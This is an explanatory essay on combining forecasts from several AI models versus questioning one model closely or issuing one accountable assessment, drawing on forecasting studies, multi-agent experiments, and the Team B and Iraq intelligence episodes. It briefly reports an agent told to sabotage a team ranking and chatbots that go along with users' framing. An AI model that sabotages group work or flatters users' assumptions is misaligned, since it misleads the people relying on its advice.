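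The differences are small, based on 113 questions and reported without confidence intervals, and the researchers chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on. The ranking is more believable than the exact size of the differences. The results suggest that a ministry that already has GPT-5 gains little by adding Gemini.

Douven tested whether a computer could learn such weights from past questions. He asked 15 models with no internet access for probabilities on 254 questions from Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. The learned methods trained on the 160 older questions. He then tested the pools on the other 94, whose outcomes came after the newest model's training data ended, so no model could remember the answers.

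| Method | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a learned weight for each model) | 0.241 |
| Answering 50% every time | 0.250 |
| Small neural network | 0.264 |
| Plain average | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

Both learned methods beat every individual model. The weights in the logistic regression tended to be larger for models whose errors were more independent (rank correlation 0.48) and had almost no relation to accuracy (−0.08). Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so the combined forecast fell when those models' forecasts rose.

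But the plain average did worse than answering 50% every time, and the best method did only slightly better. The logistic regression beat the plain average on just 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from much better scores on some of them. Douven also found that a two-model formula, which rises with Gemini Pro's forecast and falls with Claude Haiku's, scored 0.243. He takes this as evidence that the models' errors complement each other. However, the formula can only produce probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73, and on hard questions, staying that close to 50% improves the score of almost any overconfident forecaster.

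*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, sorting 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping comparisons, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. It tested whether two weaker forecasters could together match the strongest. With weights learned on separate questions, at least one weaker pair matched the strongest in 11 of the 16 comparisons and came within 5% of its Brier score in all 16. A user would still have to find that pair among roughly 70 candidates. Adding more models did not consistently help, as one would expect from the effective-number formula.

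Combining sources that work in different ways may be more promising. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that searches the news before it forecasts, and tests whether adding its forecasts to prediction-market prices, which reflect the bets of many people, improves accuracy. On one set of questions, the market had a Brier score of 0.111 and the AI 0.126, but a weighted combination with about a third of the weight on the AI scored 0.106, better than either alone. On another set, the AI scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, and adding the market price made the AI's score slightly worse.

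Learning weights for the models requires a record of many similar questions with known outcomes, and stable correlations between the models. A ministry that closes schools once in a decade has no such record, and Dudley and Eisenberg caution that correlations between disease models shift over time. The ministry could instead use a simpler method they suggest, grouping similar models, combining the forecasts within each group, and then combining the groups' forecasts.

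Giving models current information may be a better first step than pooling their forecasts. On 64 prediction-market questions, the system in *AIA Forecaster* scored 0.100 with internet search and 0.361 without it (lower is better), a far larger gain than any pooling method in these studies produced. The ministry should give its models current hospital data before buying more, even though shared data may make the models' errors more alike.

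### When to push the average further from the middle

An average can also be too cautious. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) illustrates this with a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see a different flip, and both flips are heads. Each expert correctly gives a 2/3 chance of heads on the next flip, so their average is 2/3. But someone who had seen both flips would say 3/4.

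Forecasters correct for this by *extremising*, which means moving a pooled probability away from the middle. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use this formula, where p is the pooled probability:

new probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

When a is greater than 1, the result moves towards 0 or 1. With a = 2, for example, 0.7 becomes 0.84. The first of the two reasons given for this adjustment is the coin problem, in which each person keeps their forecast closer to 0.5 because they know others may have information they lack. The second is that random errors distort the mean near the ends of the scale. If the right answer is 0.99, errors can lower a forecast a lot but raise it by at most 0.01, so the mean is too low.

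Baron and colleagues tried the formula on 80 two-option questions about international events from a large forecasting study. Among people who rated themselves as more expert, the average forecast's score improved from 0.187 to 0.148 (lower is better) with a = 2.43. Among those who rated themselves as less expert, it improved from 0.196 to 0.139 with a = 3.08. Baron and colleagues expected the less expert group to need a higher a because its members made more cautious forecasts. They chose each value of a to fit the same questions, so the gains on new questions would probably be smaller.

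In *AIA Forecaster*, a single run of the system scored 0.118 (lower is better) and the average of ten runs scored 0.114. The average was then extremised, or moved further from 50%, using a value fixed in advance (about 1.73), which lowered the score to 0.108. Ten runs of one system use mostly the same information, so this last improvement probably came mainly from correcting forecasts that were too close to 50%.

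According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the less information the forecasters have in common, the larger the push should be. If both experts had seen the same flip of the coin, 2/3 would have been right. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) adds that extremising is likely to help when even the best-informed forecaster knows much less than the group. The ministry therefore has much more reason to extremise when one model has hospital data, another has employment data and a third has records of past closures than when three chatbots have read the same news.

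The direction of the push can matter more than its size. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2022) recommends pushing the forecast away from the base rate, meaning how often such events usually happen, instead of away from one half. Suppose hospitals run out of beds in 10% of comparable outbreaks, and two models with unrelated evidence each forecast 20%. Pushing away from one half with a = 2 lowers the forecast to 6%, even though both models' evidence makes a shortage more likely than usual. Each model's evidence raised the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25, and applying that factor twice to the base-rate odds gives a probability of 36%.

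Extremising makes a pooled forecast worse when the forecast is already on the wrong side, or when the members are already overconfident. In Douven's experiment, averaging the models' log-odds, which gives more influence to very confident forecasts, did even worse than the median. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that their pooling method made forecasts less extreme than the average in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data. This happened much more often when the individual forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) concludes that extremising is not certain to help, though a small adjustment is more likely to improve a forecast than worsen it.

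The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* points out that somebody also has to choose the size of the push. An official who wants the schools closed could pick a value of *a* that turns a 60% risk into an 80% one. Publishing the value before the forecasts arrive would prevent this.

### A question that every model shares

All of these methods need the models to answer the same question. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecasting task as one whose target, time horizon and rule for deciding the outcome are fixed before anyone forecasts. Peng and colleagues likewise combine only forecasts of the same event. The models in the Aitchison study saw "Discord will announce plans to sell shares before July" only after someone had decided what would make it true. The studies therefore show how to get better answers, but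 they don't test whether a panel would have found a better question.

This is a serious limit for the school-closure decision. Suppose the ministry asks, "If we close schools for four weeks, will hospitals stay within capacity?" Adding models and weighting them well may improve the answer, but no average will account for the lost lessons. The frame is in the question, so pooling the answers doesn't remove it. A well-scored forecast may even make framing capture more likely, because an official who trusts the number has less reason to ask what it leaves out.

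Averaging answers to different questions is worse, because the result has no meaning. If adviser A gives an 80% chance that a closure will "work", meaning that it keeps hospitals below capacity, and adviser B gives a 30% chance, but takes "work" to mean that it leaves children's later earnings unharmed, the average of 55% doesn't estimate the probability of any event.

Some of B's information can still reach the pooled forecast. If the question is whether any hospital will have to turn patients away, B's estimate of how many nurses will stay home with their children should raise the probability. But the minister will see only that the risk went up from, say, 30% to 40%. She won't learn that nurses were the reason, so nothing will prompt her to consider emergency childcare. This is the best argument for keeping the answers separate.

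*AIA Forecaster* provides some evidence that disagreements between forecasts are worth examining even when accuracy is the only goal. A language model asked to pick the best of ten forecasts scored 0.119, worse than the plain average's 0.114 (lower is better). But when the model listed the disagreements, searched for facts to settle them, and changed the average only when it was highly confident, it scored 0.1125. This small gain came from examining differences that averaging alone would have hidden.

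### Pooling over several questions

Forecasters can reply that the ministry could ask the same question in several ways and pool the answers. Peng and colleagues mention that ForecastBench, the benchmark they used, already includes combined forecasts from three models under three kinds of prompt. Rewording should reduce the effect of words like "saved" and "lost", since half the prompts can ask about hospitals coping and half about hospitals running out of beds.

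Research on human judgement partly supports this. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, asked people to estimate how strongly two quantities were related, and found that asking each person in several ways and averaging their answers could improve the estimates. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* also found that averaging across methods could improve such estimates, but that adding experts generally helped much more than adding methods. Douven used only one prompt for his 15 models, so his results can't show how much rewording would have added.

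Different wordings of a question about beds are all still about beds. To widen the frame, the ministry has to ask about different outcomes, for instance:

- Will any hospital run out of staffed beds?
- Will more than 5% of nurses miss shifts to look after children?
- Will reading scores next summer be lower than last year's?

The models' answers to each question can then be pooled separately. The ministry would need forecasts both for closing the schools and for keeping them open, but it could later check only those for the choice it made.

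This is a good reply to the charge that pooling restricts the minister to a single measure, but someone still has to choose the questions. If officials write the list, it will cover only what they have already thought of, which may not include the nurses. If each model first proposes its own questions without seeing the others', the ministry keeps the models separate while the problem is being framed and combines their answers only afterwards.

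That mixture seems better than either method alone for decisions that depend heavily on facts that can be checked later. But it doesn't produce the single number that made pooling attractive. The minister would receive separate forecasts about beds, nurses and reading scores, and would have to decide herself how to weigh them.

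## The case for questioning one strong model closely

To get each model's own questions before pooling the answers, the ministry must brief several models and compare what they produce. A sceptic would say that officials could spend the same hours questioning one leading chatbot, which can already discuss epidemics, labour markets and past closures. Any chatbot they add will usually be weaker than the best one, and somebody has to read what it writes.

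### Six answers from the best model

In 2024 the evidence seemed to favour combining models. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which several language models answer the same request, and another layer of models uses all their answers to write a better one. Using only open models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni scored 57.5%.

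Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, asked whether the gain came from mixing different models or just from having several answers to merge. In the mixed version of their experiment, six models each wrote an answer and an aggregator model merged them. In the other, called Self-MoA, the best of the six wrote all six answers and the same aggregator merged them. The mixture scored 59.1% and Self-MoA 65.7%. On their own, the best model scored 53.1% and the worst 25.4%.

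Li and colleagues explain this as a trade between quality and diversity. Different models give more varied answers, but most of them are worse than the best one, so mixing lowers the average quality of what the aggregator reads. To see which matters more, they tried about 70 combinations of models and settings on each of three tests and fitted this equation:

score = α × quality + β × diversity + constant

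Quality is the average accuracy of the models that wrote the answers, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct answers among the six. Li and colleagues put both on a common scale so their coefficients can be compared.

| Test | Quality (α) | Diversity (β) | α divided by β |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 2.56 | 1.84 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning about code (CRUX) | 4.55 | 1.42 | 3.2 |
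| Mathematics (MATH) | 4.72 | 2.84 | 1.7 |

Diversity helped on all three tests, but quality helped more. In a further experiment, the researchers merged 30 answers from one model and then added a second model. Accuracy rose by around 2% when the second model was about as good as the first, but fell by more than 1.5% when it was about 5% worse.

Self-MoA also beat the best mixture by an average of 3.8 points across the three tests, but only because the researchers used the best model for each test, such as a mathematics model for mathematics. A ministry seldom knows which model is best on school closures. When Li and colleagues used a single model throughout, two of the 13 mixtures beat it by less than half a point. Their models are also old and mostly small by current standards. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that a diverse panel of equally accurate models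 beats Self-MoA.

These tests also score answers to a fixed question, so the best model could make few mistakes in six answers and still leave lost schooling out of all of them.

### What gets lost between models

Tran and Kiela offer a more general argument for a single model. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), they call the correct answer Y, everything that a single model has in front of it C, and the messages that pass between the models in a team M. If the team produces its messages from C alone, a standard result in information theory gives:

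I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here *I* stands for how much one thing reveals about another. If one model reads the full hospital file and sends a summary to a second model, the summary can't contain more information about the beds than the file does.

Tran and Kiela then compared a single model with five team designs on questions that require several facts in sequence, giving each the same budget of tokens (fragments of words) for reasoning. With 500 tokens, the single model answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average, and the best team design, a debate, answered 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the debate led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but that budget is too small for useful reasoning.

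The argument assumes that the single model makes full use of what it reads. Models often miss things in long or cluttered documents, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up with the single model when that happens. The argument also assumes that no other member of the team has extra information. If adviser B has wage records that the chatbot wasn't given, B's report adds information and the inequality doesn't apply. A supporter of the single model would reply that the ministry should give the chatbot the wage records too.

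### When models confer

Many systems let the models talk to each other before answering. Psychologists have long tested this kind of discussion in human groups with *hidden profile* tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, while those favouring the right one are scattered among the members. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models.

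In one task, four agents must choose between North Hill, East Town and West City. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill and that the two towns have shelter or supplies. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out both the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, reached by its driveway. Nobody tells the agents that they know different things.

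Across 15 models, groups of AI agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. The best groups, made up of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents, reached 67.1%. Larger groups gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points for groups of three and less than one point for groups of seven. On three of the tasks, human groups also did worse than people who had all the facts, scoring 38.5% after discussion compared with 60.4%.

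The starting point is low partly because the researchers kept a computer-generated task only if GPT-4.1 usually solved it with all the facts and usually failed with only some of them. But this selection didn't prevent the agents from telling each other what they knew.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports a similar test with two options, groups of four agents and 400 runs per model. Most models' groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, worse than chance, because the facts shared by all the agents favored the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model, chose correctly in about 85%. Single agents with all the facts were right almost every time. The problem may therefore shrink considerably as models get stronger, though even Mythos 5 did worse in a group than alone.

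When models confer, they can also fail to use expertise they know one of them has. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent, the expert, had the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. Even when the researchers told the team which agent was the expert, the team's error was 82% larger than the expert's. In one discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because the crew would be on the sunlit side in heated suits. Another agent acknowledged the argument but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more had larger errors, and so did larger teams. However, compromising also limited the damage from an agent that the researchers had told to sabotage the ranking.

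Pappu and colleagues also report losses of 6.3% to 41.1% on five standard AI tests, measured against an ideal team that always picks the right member for each question. The teams scored within two points of the best single model on four of the tests and were clearly behind it only in mathematics (63.0% against 73.5%). A ministry that let its models confer might lose little accuracy, but it would pay for four models to get roughly the performance of one.

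### Why separate reports avoid this problem

Li, Naito and Shirado changed the rules of the discussion to find out where it went wrong. They used GPT-4.1 agents on three tasks:

| Rule | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 23.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 10.0% |
| Agents receive an instruction to share everything | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents has to dissent | 49.2% |
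| Two of the four agents have to dissent | 34.2% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts before the discussion | 96.7% |

The agents could reason well enough once all the facts had been shared. People who want separate answers recommend something close to full disclosure before discussion, since each adviser writes a complete report before seeing the others'. These results therefore count against letting the advisers confer first, but they don't weaken the case for separate reports.

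These results do not support collecting separate recommendations and counting votes. Before any discussion, the GPT-4.1 agents chose the right option less than 1% of the time, so a ministry that polled them individually would almost always have chosen the wrong one. The useful part of each report was the information only its author had. Somebody has to read all the reports, and the high scores of single agents with complete information suggest that one strong model could do it.

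That model would have to work from the original reports. In the technology newsletter *Why one AI is better than four* (2026), Azhar and Warren recall an earlier test in which they blended several models' answers, and the blend kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that only one model had proposed. In the school-closure case, emergency childcare is such an idea, because only B proposes it.

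Discussion can still be useful later. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which it improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. They also cite research suggesting that agents conform less when each has its own evidence. The ministry could let its advisers respond to each other after they submit their reports.

### Getting rival frames out of one model

An official who relies on one model doesn't have to accept its first framing. Allison wrote three accounts of the Cuban crisis himself, and a chatbot can be pushed to do something similar in several ways:

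- **Other problem statements.** Before asking for advice, the official asks for five different descriptions of the problem, such as "how to keep hospitals staffed" or "how to limit lost learning", with the options that follow from each.
- **Assigned perspectives.** In separate conversations, the official tells the model to answer as a head teacher, a hospital manager or a parent paid by the hour.
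- **Arguing the opposite.** Once the model has recommended closure, the official asks for the best case against it and for the evidence that would change the recommendation.

*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) is the most detailed test of assigned perspectives. Yao put 100 open-ended questions from real users, on subjects such as religion, gender politics and AI ethics, to seven chatbots. A language model split the replies into individual opinions, and Yao measured how far apart they were in meaning. Telling a chatbot to consider diverse perspectives or making its choice of words more random made almost no difference. Giving it an occupation in one sentence, such as elementary school teacher, widened the range of opinions about 2.5 times as much as the best of these other methods.

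Adding a name, age, race and location to a persona's occupation didn't reliably help, and with some models it narrowed the range of opinions. Using more personas worked better. When Yao divided 20 personas into four groups, between 59% and 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group were missing from another, compared with about 30% expected by chance. Plain follow-up questions such as "What other thoughts do you have on this topic?" also widened the range, even without a persona.

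Yao found that detailed personas increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46% when each persona answered alone and by 82% when each also answered follow-up questions, but by only 15% when the personas talked to each other. An official who wants a head teacher's view and a hospital manager's view should therefore ask for them in separate conversations.

These results show that a role can change the substance of an answer as well as its tone. They don't show that the extra opinions would help anyone decide, and Yao acknowledges that the measures could reward implausible or irrelevant ones. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that expert roles made answers longer and apparently deeper but less clear, without a matching gain in information. Both findings could be right if a single role improves an answer very little and most of the benefit comes from comparing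 several. In that case the choice of roles matters, and *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) reports that the set of personas that best represents a population isn't necessarily the one that draws out the widest range of ideas. The ministry might learn more from a night-shift nurse and a school bus operator than from a balanced sample of voters.

The other two methods have weaker support. Tran and Kiela tested a method similar to asking for other problem statements, in which they told a model to identify ambiguities in the question, propose interpretations and choose one before answering. With 500 tokens, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 39.1% to 42.3% on one set of questions and lowered it from 60.0% to 45.0% on another. But these were factual questions with one intended reading, where looking for other readings may just waste effort, whereas a school closure has several reasonable readings.

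One dissenter doubled the score in HiddenBench, but the other agents there had facts to draw out, whereas a model arguing against itself has only what it already knew. Yao also found that telling agents to seek disagreement in a discussion produced no wider a range of opinions than a neutral instruction did.

### Advisers that accept the question as posed

All these methods depend on an official suspecting that the frame is too narrow. It would be safer if the model raised the problem itself. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note from April, looked at whether current chatbots do this. Its author invented four requests for advice, wrote down what a good answer to each would include, and compared this with the answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

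In one scenario, the head of an AI company asks for help after the safety team recommends a pause that competitors are unlikely to match. The author wanted the chatbots to ask whether one person should be making the decision, and to suggest options besides pausing and continuing, such as a 90-day pause with fixed criteria or a direct approach to the rival companies. But they mostly analysed the strategic situation in detail and rarely questioned the process. In another scenario, a Senate aide asks which health bills to prioritise, and a couple of the chatbots mentioned the importance of a pandemic preparedness bill, but only in passing.

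Forethought calls the conclusions "very tentative", and they rest on a couple of days' work. The same person wrote the scenarios, chose the standard and judged the answers, and the note includes no scores. Developers have also released newer models since April. Still, the pattern fits the evidence that chatbots tend to go along with what users already think. It also weakens the case for a simple panel, because all three companies' chatbots often accepted the question as posed, so adding two more would not have helped that chief executive much.

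The note proposes a remedy that works with a single model. Its draft instructions for AI developers would have an adviser point out missing options and ask whether the decision process matches the stakes, especially for unusually consequential decisions. The author worries that users would find this annoying if done too often. The note gives examples of ideal replies but doesn't test whether the instructions would produce them.

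### Can a model list what it has left out?

People who favour several models reply that a model can't be relied on to list what its own ontology leaves out. That is true of a simulation such as adviser A. A chatbot can discuss parents' jobs, but it may not bring them up unless someone else does first.

Some evidence supports the doubt. In HiddenBench, GPT-4.1 agents told to share everything still failed more than half the time, although they had the decisive facts. Anthropic also found that copies of a model tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started work on a computer game, 18 gave their first code branch the same name. When the company asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of the same two kinds of program. Asking the same model again may therefore produce the same omission.

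Switching to another leading chatbot may not solve this. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) found that the most accurate models it tested tended to answer in similar patterns, and suggests that they share blind spots. The argument for consulting other models is therefore strongest when they use different methods or evidence.

Yao's results, however, show that a few well-chosen roles bring out opinions that the default answer lacks. A chatbot playing a hospital manager may well mention nurses with young children. But it can't estimate how many nurses in this country's hospitals would stay at home without staffing records and a way of analysing them. So questioning one model closely is a better substitute for B's list of concerns than for B's estimates. If the chatbot can run A's simulation and B's economic model itself, the ministry has only one adviser to question, but it still needs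 both models.

None of these studies compared the options that a well-questioned chatbot lists with those that structurally different models reveal. The ministry could make this comparison itself. Officials would question the chatbot first and save its list of problems and options, then read the reports from A, B and C and count what was new. If B's reports added nothing over several decisions, the ministry could stop paying for them.

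## The case for one accountable assessment

Suppose B's reports do keep adding useful information, so the ministry keeps paying for them. A minister can then quote A's forecast of full hospitals to argue for closing the schools, or B's figures on lost earnings to argue for keeping them open, and in either case truthfully claim to have followed expert advice. If the decision goes badly, A's developers can reply that nobody asked them about lessons, and B's developers can reply that nobody asked them about infections.

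Those who favour a single assessment want to take the choice between reports away from the minister. A named body, such as a panel under the chief medical officer, would read all the reports, weigh them and issue one document with its conclusion, its reasons and any dissent. The members would sign the document and answer for it. The minister could still overrule them, but she would have no second report to cite. AI makes this argument more pressing, because officials can order another AI report in minutes and delete it if they dislike it, whereas a rival team of human experts would take months and would know that its report existed.

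American intelligence has worked roughly this way since 1950. On major questions the agencies agree on one text, called a National Intelligence Estimate, and an agency that disagrees can record its dissent in it. In 1976 and 2002, officials who distrusted the agencies' view commissioned a rival analysis. Those two cases supply much of the evidence for and against a single assessment.

### How Team B got its members

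The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was a group of executives, retired officers and public figures who reviewed the intelligence agencies' work. *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1978) traces the exercise to the board's belief that the agencies' estimates of Soviet nuclear forces understated Soviet progress. In August 1975 the board's chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford. William Colby, who ran the CIA, delayed the proposal by asking the board to examine an existing estimate first. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and asked again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, places the episode in a dispute, dating back to 1960, over how to produce estimates.

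Three teams of outsiders worked from the same secret data as the agencies' own analysts. Two studied technical questions about Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. The third, which studied Soviet aims, is the one now known as Team B.

Team B's instructions favored one answer. Its declassified report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), describes the team's task as determining whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates suggested. Nobody asked the team for the case that they were less ambitious. The team also acknowledged that its members came from analysts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat.

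Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team after the CIA had failed to recruit two other people. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, recalls that he took two names from the CIA's list of candidates and proposed the other members himself, with Bush's approval. The Senate committee says that the advisory board also actively helped choose the three teams, but Pipes denies that it did so for his. The ten members included Paul Nitze, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, and Paul Wolfowitz, a young arms-control official. Pipes had asked whether he should judge between competing views or argue for one. Officials told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the estimate.

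### What Team B got right and wrong

Team B mainly accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an opponent reasons as you would. American strategists generally thought that nobody could win a nuclear war and that nuclear weapons were therefore useful only to deter one. Team B argued that the agencies had read the same belief into Soviet weapons programmes, although Soviet military writers openly discussed how to fight and win a nuclear war. This criticism of the agencies' frame was useful. Howard Stoertz, the official in charge of the estimate, later gave the B Teams some of the credit for analysts' greater attention to Soviet military doctrine.

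The team's specific judgements have fared much worse:

| Subject | Official estimates, as Team B described them | Team B | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Mainly for targets in Europe and China | Able to reach the United States, with perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | The Soviet Union had 235 in 1984 |
| Finding American missile submarines | Little chance of success in the open ocean within ten years | Chance not zero, and some new detection systems possibly already in use | No public evidence of a system that put the submarine fleet at risk |
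| Economy | Civilian needs limit military spending | Defence has almost first call on a "large and expanding" economy | The economy stagnated, and the CIA found in 1983 that weapons purchases had barely grown since 1976 |
| Nuclear war | Soviet leaders mainly want to deter one | Soviet leaders want to be able to fight and win one | Military plans aimed at winning, but political leaders tried hard to avoid a war |

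The passage on submarines shows how Team B's own frame affected its reading of the evidence. The Soviet navy had spent heavily on ways to find submarines without using sound, yet American intelligence had not identified a working system. This could have counted as evidence against the threat, but Team B called the absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed a system in secret.

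Raymond Garthoff, a historian of Soviet policy and former diplomat, concluded from the declassified records that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. Pipes maintained in 2003 that later evidence had fully proved his point about Soviet nuclear strategy. The political scientist Richard Betts argues more convincingly that the two sides were partly answering different questions. Soviet plans for fighting a war, if one came, were clearly offensive, and almost nobody disputed that. Pipes did not distinguish those plans from Soviet leaders' willingness to start a war.

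Defenders still value the exercise for its method. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing mirror-imaging and other habits, and argues that some of them persist in American intelligence. That is a fair claim about the critique, but it doesn't make Team B's forecasts more accurate.

The rival reports also left out some of the same things. The Senate committee criticised both for concentrating on military hardware and saying little about world events outside the arms race. Competition between the teams did not correct this, because both were addressing much the same question.

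### The leaks and the politics

The two sides met at CIA headquarters on 5 November 1976. The agency sent junior analysts, some barely out of graduate school, to face generals, ambassadors and professors. By Pipes's account, one question from Team B left an analyst unable to speak. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also thought the two sides were unevenly matched. It found the two technical teams much more useful, as both sides made concessions there, while the debate on Soviet aims settled little.

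Accounts differ on how far Team B changed the official estimate. Pipes remembers the agency's team presenting a revised position in December that agreed with his on every essential point. Stoertz replied that the agencies had been growing more worried for years, mainly because the Soviet build-up continued. He said they had accepted some of the B Teams' points without simply adopting their views. The committee also rejected a press account that said Team B had completely reversed the estimate.

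The public learned of all this from leaks. The *Boston Globe* described Team B's work on 20 October, before the team had finished, and the *New York Times* put the story on its front page on 26 December. Jimmy Carter, who had promised new arms talks and a smaller defence budget, was about to become president. Team B's report was still secret ten years later, so newspaper readers could not compare it with the official estimate. The Senate committee said the details had reached readers in "garbled and one-sided form", and could not establish who was responsible.

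Senator Gary Hart called the Team B exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. Pipes answered that the advisory board had first asked for it well before anyone knew who would win the election. That is a good defence of Team B's origins, but it doesn't address what happened afterwards. Nitze had helped to found the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher defence spending, and Pipes joined its executive committee in 1977. According to Pipes, who was proud of the influence, nearly thirty of the Committee's members received senior posts in the first weeks of Ronald Reagan's presidency.

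The senators also disagreed about whether a one-sided team was a mistake. Their committee concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to pick people who doubted the earlier estimates, since their job was to find out why those estimates had misled. A one-sided team works for writing a critique, but it works badly if readers take the critique for a second estimate, because they can't tell how much of the conclusion came from the evidence and how much from the choice of members.

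Bush's own verdict is unclear. Pipes reports that Bush told Congress he strongly favoured competitive analysis, but other accounts quote him as concluding that the approach "lends itself to manipulation for purposes other than estimative accuracy".

### The Iraq briefing that nobody adopted

In July 2002 Wolfowitz, by then Deputy Secretary of Defense, told his special assistant and two people from Douglas Feith's policy office at the Pentagon to re-examine reports of contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda. They asked how the reports would look to someone who did not assume that Iraq's secular rulers and Islamic extremists would never cooperate. Like the charge of mirror-imaging, this was a legitimate question about framing.

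The resulting briefing went well beyond the evidence. It described a "mature symbiotic relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaeda and listed as a "known contact" a meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohammed Atta, who led the hijackers of 11 September 2001. The intelligence agencies could not verify that meeting, and later evidence showed that it had not happened. A Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who checked the 26 points in a related memo disagreed with more than half.

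Different officials then saw different versions. Thomas Gimble, the Pentagon's acting Inspector General, described the sequence at a February 2007 hearing, printed as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008). In August 2002, the staff briefed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and then CIA director George Tenet. Five days after Tenet's briefing, agency analysts met the policy staff and offered to let them add their disagreements to a CIA report as footnotes. The staff declined, saying a policy office should not footnote an intelligence report. In September they briefed the White House without correcting the disputed points, and added a slide about "fundamental problems" in how the agencies were assessing the evidence. They had left that slide out of Tenet's briefing, and the agencies had no chance to reply.

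Gimble found the work legal and authorised but "inappropriate". He thought anyone who presents unvetted claims that differ from the agencies' judgement has a duty to present both sides.

The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (2007), in *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report*, rejected the finding. It argued that senior officials had ordered the work, that they obviously knew it differed from the agencies' view, and that the criticism would discourage people from challenging intelligence. It also noted that Tenet himself had told Congress of "solid reporting" of high-level contacts over a decade. The worry about discouraging challenges has some force, since the Senate intelligence committee unanimously found in 2004 that policymakers' probing questions had improved the CIA's work on terrorism. Some analysts said the questions had led them to information they had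 missed.

But one part of this defence supports the case for accountability. The policy office stressed that every version of the briefing was marked as a draft, and that Feith had never adopted it as his office's view. So a briefing that nobody would take responsibility for had reached the deputy national security adviser and the vice president's chief of staff about six months before the invasion of Iraq.

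The agencies' more cautious view on al-Qaeda held up better. Fox News' *Pentagon Defends Pre-Iraq War Intelligence* notes that the 9/11 Commission found no evidence of a collaborative relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

### The official estimate was wrong too

The single official assessment of Iraq's weapons was wrong. In the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most agencies also thought it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

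The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it did not think the evidence added up to a "compelling case" that Iraq had an integrated programme to acquire nuclear weapons. Most agencies believed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the bureau thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. It also called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The Energy Department, whose experts knew enrichment technology best, agreed with the bureau about the tubes but still thought that the nuclear programme had restarted.

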